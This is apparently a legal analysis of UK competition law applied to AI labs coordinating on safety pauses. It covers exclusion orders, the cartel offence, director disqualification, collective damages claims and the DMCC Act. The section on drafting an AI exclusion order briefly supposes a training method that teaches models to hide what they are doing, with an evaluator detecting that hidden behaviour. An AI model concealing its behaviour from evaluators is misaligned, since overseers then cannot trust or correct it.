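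The submarine order is a useful model for national security cooperation, but an AI order would reduce competition much more. The three submarine companies each had a monopoly over a different part of the work, and the ministry thought they competed with each other only a little, whereas the leading AI labs compete for the same customers.

### A fuel order that waits for an emergency

*The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012* deals with disruption to fuel supplies, and its structure would suit AI best. The government and the fuel industry agree a protocol in advance. Only the Secretary of State can activate it, by deciding that there is a significant disruption or a threat of one, and it stays active only while the disruption lasts. During that time, the companies may make further agreements to carry out the protocol.

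When individual exemptions still existed, the major oil companies notified the competition authority of a plan for supplying essential users in an emergency, and the authority concluded that the plan deserved exemption. This suggests that some emergency cooperation could satisfy section 9 without an order.

Ministers activated the fuel protocol in September 2021, when drivers were queuing at petrol stations. According to the government's *Statement following meeting between the Business Secretary and fuel industry*, Kwasi Kwarteng met executives on a Sunday and agreed that evening to exempt the industry so that it could share information and direct fuel to the places that needed it most. The government said that refineries and terminals had plenty of fuel. The problem was local demand and a shortage of drivers, so the threshold for activation was not especially high.

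### What the supermarkets could and could not do

In spring 2020, ministers made five orders in about five weeks to deal with the coronavirus pandemic. The orders covered groceries, health services in England, health services in Wales, ferries across the Solent to the Isle of Wight, and dairy produce. Ministers revoked the two health orders and the ferry order in 2021, and made another order for health services in England in 2022.

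The dairy order (vLex, 2020) may interest labs most, because the government said at the time that the industry might cooperate to reduce production temporarily, which is a limit on output. The closure of cafés and restaurants had left farmers with too much milk. Ministers made the order on 30 April and used their power to backdate it.

The groceries order shows how an emergency exclusion works. A minister signed *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* at 1 p.m. on 27 March, laid it before Parliament ninety minutes later and brought it into force the next day. It also protected agreements made since 1 March.

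It permitted eight kinds of cooperation between retailers and suppliers. They could coordinate limits on purchases, the range of goods they sold, their opening hours and temporary closures. They could share staff, facilities and daily information about stock. They could also work together to help vulnerable shoppers and critical workers, and to supply areas at risk of shortages. A separate list covered delivery and storage companies.

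The rest of competition law still applied. Supermarkets could agree that nobody should buy more than two packs of pasta, but they could not share information about its cost or price. An agreement had to be for preventing or reducing disruption caused by coronavirus, and it lost its protection if it restricted competition in any other way.

The companies had 14 days to give the Secretary of State their names, the date of the agreement, a description of it and the groceries concerned. They had to notify agreements already in operation within 14 days of the order taking effect. Notification was a condition of the exclusion, so a company that missed the deadline risked falling under the prohibition. The Secretary of State had to publish a register of notified agreements.

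The order had no fixed end date. Once there was no longer a significant disruption or threat, the Secretary of State had to publish at least 28 days' notice of the end of the period of cooperation. Ministers revoked the order on 8 October 2020 because they thought the exceptional reasons for it no longer applied, according to K&L Gates' *Disapplying Competition Law* (2021). Ten weeks later they made *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, which took effect in January 2021 and expired at the end of March.

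### What an AI order would need to specify

An AI order could combine the fuel order's trigger with the groceries order's list of permitted activities. The table outlines such an order for a specific danger, such as a training method that teaches models to hide what they are doing.

| Term | Possible wording for AI | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Any developer that meets published criteria and asks the Secretary of State to designate it | Submarines |
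| Covered conduct | Sharing details of a named hazard, testing for it together, and holding back affected models | Groceries |
| Trigger | A written decision by the Secretary of State, after independent technical advice, that the hazard is serious and needs joint action | Fuel |
| Records | Notice to the government within 14 days, minutes of every meeting, and a public register without dangerous technical details | Groceries |
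| Banned subjects | Prices, costs, customers, and plans for models the hazard does not affect | Groceries, but wider |
| End date | Cooperation stops after 60 days unless the Secretary of State renews it; the whole order expires after two years | Fuel and carbon dioxide |

The order would need to ban labs from discussing prices, though this would protect competition less than it did in the grocery sector. It should also bar them from discussing training schedules and release dates, except for the models they are holding back.

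The fixed end date is modelled on *The Competition Act 1998 (Carbon Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021*, which let producers and distributors of carbon dioxide cooperate during a shortage and expired on 31 January 2022. A fixed date is safer than requiring cooperation to end once the danger has passed, because experts may never agree that an AI danger is over.

Suppose an evaluator finds the hidden behaviour in one lab's new model. The Secretary of State activates the order on Monday, and by Wednesday four labs have agreed to hold back models trained in the same way. They notify the agreement and begin joint tests. A fifth lab, which does not use that training method, carries on as usual. If the four also agree to postpone an unrelated coding assistant, the exclusion does not cover that promise.

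### Is an order a good idea?

One advantage of an exclusion order is speed. The CMA took almost a year to give an opinion on the WWF-UK proposal, whereas ministers activated the fuel protocol in an evening. They could do so only because the order already existed. K&L Gates dates the carbon dioxide exemption to 1 October 2021, but ministers did not make the order until 20 October, and it took effect on 15 November. If ministers want labs to act within days, they should make the order before the emergency.

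An order also gives labs more certainty than CMA guidance, which cannot stop a customer from suing. If Chapter I does not apply to an agreement, there is no infringement on which to base a fine or a damages claim. Nor is the agreement void under the Act, so a lab that held back its model might be able to sue a partner that broke the agreement and released first. But an order only changes UK law, so it would not end the American lawsuit.

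The most serious objection is that an order could entrench the largest labs. Ministers would probably consult those labs before drafting it, since the labs know most about the danger and have the most to gain. The 2021 football order illustrates the risk. The Premier League asked for it, citing heavy pandemic losses across the sport, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order*. The order let the league renew its deals with its existing British broadcasters for three more years without the usual tender. That may have helped football clubs, but it left rival broadcasters with nothing to bid for. An AI order should require labs to send hazard warnings to every affected developer, and ministers should take advice from the CMA and hear from smaller firms before making it.

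Past orders also received little scrutiny before they took effect. The submarine order had a consultation and a long assessment of costs and benefits, but ministers prepared no impact assessment for groceries. The day after Kwarteng activated the fuel protocol, he received a letter, UK Parliament's *Downstream Oil Protocol* (2021), asking how long it would last and seeking reassurance that it would not let prices spike. Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, which checks orders for legal and drafting faults, drew the second groceries order to the special attention of both Houses on 10 February 2021, when it had been in force for a month, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*. The committee did the same for the carbon dioxide order 19 days before it expired, according to UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Carbon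 Dioxide) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2021*.

K&L Gates warned that regularly suspending competition law would create uncertainty for businesses and reduce the law's importance. It thought cooperation on a long-term problem like climate change called for changes to the Chapter I rules rather than short-term measures. The same argument applies to an open-ended agreement on the pace of AI development.

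An exclusion order is also a weak way to slow AI down because it permits labs to cooperate but does not require them to. The least careful lab could refuse to join and take the others' customers. A statute could bind every lab and, through paragraph 5, protect those that complied. Ministers could reasonably make a standby order for short, specific emergencies, but a lasting limit on AI development should go through Parliament as a bill.

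The official text of the Act, updated to 8 August 2026, lists no AI order among the exclusions from Chapter I. That update came a month before Amodei called for coordinated pacing, and the list would not include an order that ministers had discussed but not made. Labs that want an order can ask ministers for one, as the Premier League did. They would have a stronger case if they identified a particular hazard, provided a draft protocol and explained why no lab could deal with the hazard alone.

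## Could executives face prosecution?

A chief executive who secretly agrees with a rival to hold back new models could go to prison for the cartel offence, which only individuals can commit (*Enterprise Act 2002*, sections 188 to 190). Signing the same agreement in public very probably would not lead to prison, even if the agreement breaches Chapter I and the company pays a large fine.

### What the offence covers

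A person commits the offence by agreeing with at least one other person that two or more undertakings will do any of the following in the UK:

- fix prices
- limit or prevent the supply of a product or service
- limit or prevent the production of a product
- divide customers or supplies between them
- rig bids

According to the CMA's *Cartel Offence Prosecution Guidance* (2014), the crime is complete when executives agree to the plan, even if the companies never carry it out.

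Agreements on price, supply or production must also be reciprocal, meaning that they restrict both companies at the same level of the supply chain. The two restrictions need not match, so an agreement would still be reciprocal if one lab promised to delay a model and the other promised not to cut its prices. OpenAI's promise in its Assist Clause to stop competing would probably fall outside the offence because it restricts only OpenAI.

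The maximum penalty is five years in prison and an unlimited fine. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the CMA and the Serious Fraud Office can prosecute, and anyone else, such as a customer or rival, needs the CMA's consent. In Scotland, the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service decides whether to prosecute.

If the executives make their agreement abroad, prosecutors can act only if somebody implements at least part of it in the UK. That limit doesn't apply if they sign in London. Legal 500's *United Kingdom Cartels* explains that the Chapter I prohibition now reaches further. It can apply to a foreign agreement even if nobody implements it in the UK, provided the agreement is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect there. The difference may not matter much for a release pause, because a lab that withholds a model from British customers is arguably implementing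 the pause in the UK.

### Does withholding a model limit supply?

A joint promise not to release new models for six months seems to fit the words "limit or prevent supply". Section 189 covers products and services that both companies would have supplied without the arrangement, so it doesn't matter that neither lab is selling its new model yet.

The executives could argue that the labs had not reduced their output, because customers could still use the existing models as much as they liked. They could also argue that the section refers to "the product or service" as if both companies supplied the same one, whereas each lab's next model is different. Prosecutors would reply that both labs sell access to advanced AI models and had agreed to keep the newest ones off the market. The prosecutors' reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

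A pause in training is less clearly a crime. The offence covers limits on production only for products, not services, and only when the production is in the UK. A lab may train its models in another country and sell them as an online service. Prosecutors could argue that a training pause limits supply because it delays the next model. But Parliament used the words "directly or indirectly" for price fixing and not for limits on supply, so the defence could argue that an indirect effect on supply is not enough.

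It is also uncertain whether section 188 covers a capability cap, because a cap prevents the supply of better models but leaves labs free to sell as many weaker ones as they like. A limit on computing power is further from the section's wording, which, unlike that of Chapter I, does not mention limits on technical development or investment.

### Why a good motive is no longer a defence

For agreements made before 1 April 2014, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant acted dishonestly. The jury had to decide whether reasonable and honest people would call the conduct dishonest, and whether the defendant realised this. An executive who delayed a product to prevent a disaster might have persuaded a jury that doing so was not dishonest.

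Parliament removed the dishonesty requirement because it made the offence hard to prosecute. According to St John's Chambers' *Criminal enforcement of competition law* (2018), prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant made one of the listed kinds of agreement and knew how it would operate. An executive's sincere fear of AI is not a defence, but it could affect the decision to prosecute or the sentence.

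Parliament replaced the dishonesty requirement with exclusions and defences that depend mostly on openness. Under the exclusions, there is no offence if the arrangements provide for the companies to give customers the relevant information before they buy, or to publish it before the arrangements start. Publication means a single notice in the London, Edinburgh or Belfast Gazette, the official journals of record. The information must name the companies and the products or services, and describe the arrangements well enough to show why they might be criminal. A separate exclusion covers agreements made to comply with a legal requirement.

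A defendant who falls outside the exclusions has three possible defences, and needs to prove only one of them on the balance of probabilities:

- When making the agreement, the defendant did not intend to conceal its nature from customers at all times before they bought.
- When making the agreement, the defendant did not intend to conceal its nature from the CMA.
- Before making the agreement, the defendant took reasonable steps to disclose its nature to professional legal advisers in order to get advice about it.

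The CMA accepts that in-house lawyers count as legal advisers, and that foreign lawyers with equivalent qualifications could too. The executive must genuinely want advice. The Act doesn't require the lawyer to approve the agreement or the executive to follow the advice.

### A public pause, a secret pause and shared test results

Suppose the chief executives of four labs sign an agreement on stage, promising not to release any new model for six months. The agreement is reciprocal and probably limits supply, so they need an exclusion or a defence. The simplest option is to publish a notice in the London Gazette before the pause begins. Telling customers when they sign up is less reliable, because existing subscribers already have contracts.

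If the executives forget the notice, the public ceremony is still strong evidence that they did not intend to hide anything from customers or the CMA. They would lose that advantage if the public text referred only vaguely to "responsible pacing" and the dates were in a private letter, because they would have concealed the nature of the arrangements.

Suppose executives agree the same pause in secret. No exclusion applies, and the first two defences fail if they meant to hide the agreement from both customers and the CMA. They could still avoid conviction by proving that they consulted lawyers first. Labs may have a good reason for secrecy, for example if an announcement would draw criminals' attention to a dangerous training method. In that case they should tell the CMA in confidence before they sign. The Act doesn't require this, but doing so would be the best evidence for the second defence.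 The CMA need not reply, and it could still fine the companies.

In the third case, the executives share only safety test results, which is not an offence because they have not agreed to any of the listed arrangements. The CMA says that even passing confidential future prices to a competitor is not a crime in itself, though it may be evidence of a cartel agreement. Chapter I also covers concerted practices, but the criminal offence requires an actual agreement. If the executives shared launch dates along with the test results and all four labs then delayed their models, investigators would look for such an agreement.

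### Would a section 9 exemption protect the executives?

The Enterprise Act contains no defence for agreements that meet the conditions in section 9 of the Competition Act. As the Enterprise Act is worded, an executive could commit a crime by making an agreement that was lawful for the company.

The Court of Appeal considered a related question in *IB v R* (2009), where a defendant in a price-fixing case argued that EU law prevented the Crown Court from trying him. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because a prosecution for the cartel offence does not decide whether the companies' agreement infringes competition law. It noted that the government had not wanted the offence to cover agreements that complied with competition law, but said this was of very limited help in interpreting the Act.

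The court thought a conflict between the two systems was unlikely because prosecutors would usually act alongside a civil case, the listed arrangements would very probably restrict competition by object, and EU competition rules applied directly in English law. The third reason no longer holds after Brexit. The court left judges to deal with any remaining conflict case by case.

A safety pause is more likely than an ordinary cartel to create a conflict between the criminal offence and the exemption. The offence targets what the CMA calls hardcore cartels, which it defines as bringing customers no countervailing benefit. A short pause after a failed test might benefit customers enough to qualify for exemption. Before 2014, an executive could have denied dishonesty by citing an honest belief that the agreement was exempt. The 2001 White Paper, quoted by the Court of Appeal in *George & Ors,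 R v* (2010), predicted that defendants would do so. Today that belief is not a defence, although an executive who got it from a lawyer before signing could rely on the legal advice defence.

The CMA's policy offers some practical protection. It focuses on cases where the harm is obvious without detailed assessment, and judging a plausible section 9 claim would require such an assessment. The CMA also considers how openly the person acted, how senior they were and whether they wanted to increase profits by depriving customers of choice. The policy lists harm to public safety and the stifling of innovation among a cartel's wider effects. Executives who agreed a safety pause could argue that they had protected the public, but prosecutors could accuse them of stifling innovation.

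A public policy exclusion order might not remove the criminal risk either. The exclusion for legal requirements would not obviously apply, because the order does not require anyone to cooperate. Ministers could solve this by making a Gazette notice a condition of any AI order.

### The record of prosecutions

The first prosecution was the most successful. It concerned marine hoses, which carry oil to and from tankers. Three men pleaded guilty in 2008 and received sentences of two and a half to three years. The Court of Appeal reduced these to between 20 months and two and a half years, according to the Office of Fair Trading's *Marine hose* (2008). Peter Whittle, the cartel's coordinator, received the longest final sentence. An outside evaluator who ran a secret pause for several labs would have a similar role and could also risk prosecution.

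The second case collapsed. The Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, accused four current and former British Airways executives of fixing prices with Virgin Atlantic, whose staff had immunity and were due to testify. In May 2010 it emerged that the whistleblower had not handed over a large number of emails that might have helped the defence, according to WilmerHale's *UK Businessman Pleads Guilty to UK Criminal Cartel Offence*. The defendants were formally acquitted.

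The third case, about galvanised steel water tanks, is the only one in which a jury weighed the evidence. One man pleaded guilty and received a suspended six-month sentence. The judge who sentenced him warned that people who join cartels "must expect prison sentences". Two others went to trial in 2015 and disputed only whether they had been dishonest. They said they had wanted to save jobs and had not profited personally, and the jury acquitted them. The speech *Stephen Blake on the UK steel tanks criminal cartel case*, by a senior CMA official, argues that such motives have no bearing on the harm cartels do.

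The last known case concerned precast concrete drainage products. Barry Cooper pleaded guilty in 2016 and received a two-year suspended sentence in 2017, according to the CMA's *Supply of precast concrete drainage products*. The CMA charged nobody else because it did not have enough evidence.

That makes five convictions since the offence took effect in 2003, all after guilty pleas. Legal 500's 2026 guide calls prosecutions "relatively rare" and mentions no later ones. All four cases began under the old law, so the amended offence and its defences appear untested.

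Executives who sign a pause openly therefore face only a remote risk of prosecution. The risk is higher if the pause is secret, because prosecutors no longer have to prove dishonesty and jurors may dislike secrecy. In a University of East Anglia survey that Blake cites, 82% of British respondents thought secrecy made price fixing more deserving of punishment, but only 27% of those who wanted price fixing punished supported prison.

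Labs and their staff also have incentives to report a secret pact. If a lab reports one before the CMA starts investigating or anyone else applies for leniency, all its current and former staff who cooperate receive immunity from prosecution. Under guidance in force since October 2025, the CMA is unlikely to give criminal immunity to the staff of companies that come forward later, according to Legal 500. The CMA also offers informants up to £250,000. Executives who joined a secret pact would therefore risk prosecution if another lab, or any employee who knew, reported it.

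### Disqualification without a conviction

Directors are more likely to be disqualified than prosecuted. Under the competition provisions of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court must disqualify a director if their company has broken competition law and their conduct makes them unfit to manage a company. Disqualification can last up to 15 years and doesn't require a criminal conviction.

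The court must consider whether the director contributed to the breach, had reasonable grounds to suspect it but did nothing, or ought to have known about it. A director who contributed can't rely on not having realised that the agreement was unlawful. The openness that protects executives from prosecution is no defence here, although it might help persuade a court that they were fit to manage a company.

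Most directors avoid a contested hearing by giving the CMA an undertaking, which has the same legal effect as a court order and usually brings a shorter ban. By late 2025 the CMA had secured the disqualification of 29 people, according to Bristows' *Bitter medicine for Cinven*. CMA records show that one director in the precast concrete case accepted a ban of seven and a half years in 2019. Four directors gave undertakings in 2023 in the CMA's *Supply of construction services* case.

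Most of the directors disqualified so far ran smaller British companies, but the CMA has begun to pursue executives of larger businesses. It has asked the High Court to disqualify a former pharmaceutical chief executive over the price of a thyroid drug, according to Chemist+Druggist's *CMA seeks to disqualify ex-pharma CEO over thyroid drug prices*. He says he is confident of his defence. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CMA was also considering action against two executives at Cinven, the private equity firm that had owned the drug's supplier. If the CMA can act against executives at a company's owner, directors of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could be at risk as well as DeepMind's own directors.

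Disqualification still depends on proving that the company broke the law. In 2024 the Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned a CMA decision about an alleged payment to keep a medicine off the market, and refused to disqualify the directors involved (Brick Court Chambers, *Competition Appeal Tribunal overturns CMA's Prochlorperazine decision*, 2024). A ban applies only to companies in the UK, so it would matter less to an executive who runs a lab from California than to one who runs a company in London.

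## Could customers sue for damages?

Customers who lost money because of an unlawful safety agreement could sue the labs, even if the CMA had reviewed the agreement and decided not to act. A few weeks' delay might cost each subscriber only a few pounds, which is too little to justify an individual claim, so the practical risk comes mostly from collective proceedings, in which one representative claims for a whole class.

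### Two kinds of claim

Anyone who has suffered loss because of an infringement can claim damages in the Competition Appeal Tribunal under section 47A of the Competition Act. A bank that builds its customer service on a lab's model could afford to sue alone. A small lab shut out by a safety standard could perhaps afford to as well, and it could also ask for an injunction.

In a follow-on claim, the CMA has already found an infringement. Its decision binds the Tribunal once any appeals are over, so the claimant has to prove only that the infringement caused a loss and how large the loss was. In a standalone claim, the claimant must also prove the infringement. Since the CMA has never ruled on an AI safety agreement, the first claim over such an agreement would probably be standalone.

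Claimants have six years to sue, or five in Scotland. For infringements since March 2017, under Schedule 8A to the Act, that period starts only when the infringement has ended and the claimant knows about it, or reasonably should. The retailers who lost their argument about the EU's *Volvo* ruling were relying on older law, so their defeat would not stop a lab's customers from claiming for the whole life of an agreement made now.

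### Opt-in, opt-out and the Tribunal's permission

Section 47B allows collective proceedings, which can be opt-in or opt-out. An opt-in claim covers only people who sign up. An opt-out claim, possible since October 2015, covers everyone in the UK who fits the class description unless they ask to leave, though people living abroad must still opt in.

The Tribunal must first certify the claim. It asks whether the representative is a suitable person to act for the class, and whether the individual claims raise common issues and suit collective proceedings. It also chooses between opt-in and opt-out proceedings. That choice decided the UK Supreme Court case *Evans v Barclays Bank Plc and others* (2025), which concerned currency traders who had shared information in online chat rooms. According to Blackstone Chambers, the court held that the Tribunal could treat the claim's very low prospects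 of success as a powerful reason to refuse an opt-out order.

*Evans* gives labs some protection against a weak claim over shared safety information, but opt-out claims are still possible. In June 2026 the Tribunal refused to withdraw an opt-out order in a case about Apple's charges to app developers, as Brick Court Chambers reported in *CAT rejects Apple decertification application in collective proceedings* (2026).

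Collective claims are also expensive, with budgets that often exceed £20 million, according to BCLP's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026). A specialist funder usually pays in return for part of any winnings. In 2023 the Supreme Court's *PACCAR* judgment cast doubt on many funding contracts, because opt-out claims may not use agreements that pay a percentage of the damages. Funders now tend to take a multiple of what they spend instead. Funding is still a constraint, and a consumer group had to drop part of a $3 billion cloud storage claim against Apple after funding difficulties (Law360's *Consumer Group Drops Part Of $3B Apple Claim Over Funding*).

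### Why CMA comfort does not bind the Tribunal

The Act gives no binding force to informal guidance or to a decision not to open a case. When the CMA says it does not expect to take enforcement action, it is describing its own plans, and a customer can still argue that the companies broke the law.

Labs could still show the Tribunal what the CMA had said, but it is uncertain how much that would help. In *Evans* the Supreme Court said that regulatory findings about different parties will generally be inadmissible, according to the law firm Ashurst. A lab therefore probably couldn't defend its testing scheme with the CMA's opinion on WWF-UK's supermarket scheme. An opinion on the lab's own agreement would be more relevant, though the CMA does not check the facts behind it. The Tribunal gave a CMA market study a "high degree of respect" in a claim against Apple, according to Expert Evidence,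 but that was before *Evans*.

A block exemption protects labs better because it changes the law that the Tribunal applies, so nobody can win damages for an agreement that meets the conditions. A claimant can still dispute the facts, such as whether the labs' combined market share was within the 25% ceiling when they signed. An exclusion order has the same effect for conduct within its terms and leaves less room for argument about market shares.

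### What the leading claims produced

*Merricks v Mastercard* shows that even a very large claim may achieve little. Walter Merricks sued in 2016 on behalf of effectively everyone who was an adult in the UK between 1992 and 2008, about 44 million people. The European Commission had found Mastercard's cross-border card fees unlawful. Merricks argued that shops had passed the cost of these fees on to all their customers, and he put the damages at about £14 billion.

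The Tribunal refused to certify the claim, partly because the loss was hard to calculate. In the UK Supreme Court's *Mastercard Incorporated and others v Walter Hugh Merricks CBE* (2020), the majority held that this was no reason to deny the class a trial. Courts must do their best with the evidence available, which lawyers call the "broad axe" approach. The Tribunal can also award one sum to the whole class without working out what each member lost.

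The claim went less well after certification. About 95% of it related to domestic transactions, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, so Merricks had to show that the unlawful cross-border fees had pushed up domestic fees. That proved very difficult, and he had sued too late over substantial parts of the claim. He settled for £200 million, about 1.4% of the amount he originally claimed.

In *Innsworth Capital v Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2026), the High Court ruled on the funder's challenge to how the Tribunal had divided the settlement. The Tribunal had allocated half to the class. The funder, which had spent more than £41 million, would recover its costs and make a profit of about £22.5 million. Splitting the whole settlement equally would have given each person about £4.50, and the Tribunal thought hardly anyone would claim that amount. It set the payment at £45, expecting only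 about 5% of the class to come forward.

*Le Patourel v BT* was the first opt-out claim to reach the end of a trial, and BT won. The claim was worth up to £1.3 billion to landline customers. The Tribunal found that BT's prices were "significantly and persistently" above the competitive benchmark but not high enough to be abusive, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* (2026).

In *Kent v Apple*, by contrast, Rachael Kent, an academic, won the first collective damages award in October 2025. She had sued on behalf of about 36 million iPhone and iPad users over the commission that Apple charges app developers. Cleary Gottlieb estimated the award at £1.5 billion, while Kent's own lawyers calculated £1.2 billion including interest, according to ARY News' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*.

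How the damages were calculated matters more to labs than the total. According to its summary, the Competition Appeal Tribunal compared Apple's commission with the rate it thought competition would have produced, which was 17.5% for distributing apps. It found that developers had passed half of the excess on to users. On a £10 app with a 30% commission, the overcharge would be £1.25 and the user's share about 63p, plus interest at 8% a year. Apple had argued that its restrictions protected users' safety, security and privacy. The Tribunal rejected this because it considered the restrictions neither necessary for those benefits nor proportionate. Although the case was about dominance, a lab defending a joint delay should expect the same questions about necessity and proportionality.

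Apple may still overturn the result. The Tribunal refused it permission to appeal, but the Court of Appeal will hold a single hearing to decide whether to grant permission and, if it does, whether the appeal succeeds. The hearing is due between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027 (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling*).

Google settled a claim by UK app developers for a record £260 million, and the Tribunal approved the settlement in September 2026 (Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*). Google has since gone to trial over a separate claim for more than £1 billion about Android apps, according to Law360's *Google Accused Of Restricting App Market At £1B Trial*.

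Companies that make AI models already face collective claims in the Tribunal. Cleary Gottlieb lists new claims in 2025 against Google, Apple, Amazon, Rightmove and Microsoft, but none of those it describes concerns an AI model. The nearest equivalent is the American lawsuit over the pacing proposals.

### A claim over a delayed model

In the earlier example, several labs hold back a new model for four weeks while they test it together. Suppose the CMA took no action and a consumer group now sues.

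The obvious class is the ten million people in the UK who were paying for one of the labs' models during the delay. The representative would probably leave out people who used free versions, because they paid nothing and their loss is even harder to value. She might also leave out the 40 million people who used the models through banks, shops and employers, since they lost only 25p each. Businesses that build products on the models could bring their own claim, much as app developers and app users have sued Apple separately. The Tribunal would then have to decide how much of their loss the businesses had passed on, so that the labs didn't pay for the same loss twice.

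Next, the Tribunal would ask what would have happened without the agreement. Each lab might have delayed its launch anyway to run its own tests. If those tests would have taken two weeks, the agreement caused only two of the four weeks of delay. The best evidence would be internal launch plans and how long each lab had tested its earlier models. A joint delay by competitors would probably count as a cartel, which would help the claimants because Schedule 8A presumes that a cartel causes loss unless the defendants prove otherwise, though it does not presume how large the loss was.

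Valuing the delay would be the hardest part. Kent could compare two rates of commission, but the labs' subscribers paid their usual price and had an older model for four weeks longer than they should have. Economists could estimate what they lost from the difference in price between a lab's older and newer models, from the number of people who upgraded after previous launches, or from a survey. The labs would reply that many subscribers would not have noticed the new model. They could also argue that missing an improvement that carried no extra charge is not a financial loss. The claimants would have a stronger case if they could show that the launch would have forced prices down. The broad axe helps with imprecise figures, but only for losses the law compensates.

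Subscribers' £20 million share of the expected benefit from fewer accidents is less than their £30 million loss, so it would not be enough for the section 9 defence. The labs could still ask the Tribunal to deduct the £20 million from the damages. Courts generally deduct a gain that the wrong itself brought the claimant, but not one that arose independently. The labs would therefore have to show, as under section 9, that the delay, and not just the testing, made subscribers safer. The gain would also be only a reduced chance of something that never happened. No UK court has ruled on such an argument, and the Tribunal might well reject it. The £30 million benefit to everyone else would not count, because those people are not claiming.

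The table shows how far these points could move the award.

| Assumption | Damages | Average per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement caused the whole delay and everyone lost £3 | £30m | £3.00 |
| Only six million subscribers lost anything | £18m | £1.80 |
| The labs would have waited two weeks anyway | £15m | £1.50 |
| Both of the last two | £9m | £0.90 |
| Everyone lost £3, less their share of the avoided accidents | £10m | £1.00 |

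Even the highest figure is not much more than the cost of bringing the case, and £3 is less than the sum that Mastercard's customers were expected to ignore. The Tribunal could refuse to certify the claim for that reason. According to BCLP, the Tribunal recently treated the balance of costs and benefits as potentially decisive when it rejected an application by Waterside Class Limited.

Longer restrictions would cost subscribers more, at £180 million for six four-week delays and £390 million for the one-year pause considered earlier. Each lab would normally be liable for the whole loss, including losses to its rivals' subscribers, and would then have to recover the other labs' shares from those labs.

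### The government's review

In August 2025 the government began reviewing the opt-out regime. It had once expected the regime to cost business about £30 million a year, but claimants had sought tens of billions of pounds over the decade, according to Wiggin's *Opt-out collective actions regime*. The call for evidence closed in October and drew about 100 responses (Department for Business and Trade's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025)).

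The outcome, published on 17 July 2026, was a further consultation. The government decided to keep the regime and limit it to competition claims for now. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The Tribunal would give more weight at certification to the strength of the claim, its cost compared with the likely return to the class, and the evidence for assessing damages.
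- Funders could take a percentage of the damages, which would reverse the effect of *PACCAR* in opt-out claims.
- The CMA could order a company to compensate the people it had harmed, in some cases using a presumed level of overcharge.
- The first company to report a cartel that nobody was yet investigating would be immune from damages, unless the victims could not otherwise recover their losses.

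The first proposal would help labs facing speculative claims, and the second would help claimants with strong ones. The last would make a secret agreement to limit pace even less stable, because the first lab to confess could escape damages as well as a fine. Compensation ordered by the CMA seems a poor fit for a delayed model, since presuming an overcharge is of little use in assessing the losses of customers who paid the normal price. None of the proposals protects firms that cooperated openly for safety reasons.

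The consultation closed on 25 September 2026. The Global Legal Post's *A new direction for UK collective actions?* expresses doubt that the reforms will be a priority for Andy Burnham's new government.

### Deterrence and compensation

The consumer group Which? defends the opt-out regime, saying it gives consumers access to justice and deters anti-competitive behaviour (Averty, Clark and colleagues, in *The Opt-out Collective Actions Regime Review*). The record so far supports the claim about deterrence better than the one about access to justice. In the first settlement to pay out, which concerned rail fares, passengers received about £216,000, while lawyers, funders and others received more than £10 million, according to BCLP.

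The risk of being sued may usefully deter labs from secretly agreeing to hold back better products, but it may also deter lawful joint tests, because a cautious lab can't always tell in advance what is lawful. Even a company that expects to win may have to spend years and tens of millions of pounds defending itself. In the example above, the labs could owe £30 million for an agreement that left the country £10 million better off after subtracting the £10 million that indirect users lost.

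That is a reason to limit the damages for some safety agreements, though not to abolish them. Parliament could protect labs that disclosed a short, specific agreement to the CMA in full and followed its conditions, while still letting customers sue over secret or open-ended agreements. If the CMA then misjudged an agreement, customers would bear the loss. That might be acceptable if each customer lost £3, but it would be much harder to justify if a business lost a year's worth of improvements.

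## What does the 2024 digital markets Act change for AI labs?

Most of the leading AI labs are American, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) makes it easier to apply UK competition law to what they do outside the UK. It widens the Chapter I prohibition and strengthens the CMA's investigation powers. It also creates a separate regime for the most powerful digital firms. The CMA has used that regime against Google and Apple, but it has not yet designated any company for supplying an AI model.

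### A pause agreed in California

Until the end of 2024, Chapter I applied to an agreement only if the parties implemented it in the UK or intended to. Section 119 of the DMCC Act removed that requirement from 1 January 2025. An agreement must still have the object or effect of restricting competition within the UK, but the link to UK trade now depends on where the parties carry it out:

- If they implement it in the UK, or intend to, it need only be capable of affecting trade there.
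- If they don't, it must be likely to affect UK trade in a way that is "immediate, substantial and foreseeable".

The National Law Review calls the change a "paradigm shift". In *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the law firm Travers Smith is less sure how much will change in practice. For AI labs, the effect depends on what they agree to stop doing.

Suppose four labs sign an agreement in San Francisco not to release any new model anywhere for six months. The old wording probably covered this, because the labs would be implementing the pause in the UK by withholding new models from British customers. But a lab could have argued that doing nothing in Britain doesn't count as implementing the agreement there. That argument now carries very little weight, because British subscribers would immediately go without the new models and the labs would know this.

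The amendment matters more if the labs agree to pause training in American data centres. They would have nothing to implement in the UK, so the old wording might well not have covered the agreement. Under the new wording, the effect on UK customers would be foreseeable and probably substantial, but the labs could argue that it wasn't immediate if the next model was a year away.

An EU case makes that argument harder. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice applied the same three-part test to Intel's deals with the computer maker Lenovo, which delayed or cancelled laptops containing a rival's chips. Intel said the deals concerned chips for delivery in China. The court considered Intel's whole strategy, which was to keep those laptops off the market everywhere, and found that the deals could have an immediate effect in Europe. A British court would probably reason the same way about a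 training pause meant to delay models worldwide.

An agreement about a product that only the US government buys would still fall outside Chapter I. The amendment also does not cover agreements and concerted practices from before 2025, so the old test would apply to the promises companies made in Seoul in May 2024, and the new test to the pacing talks of 2026.

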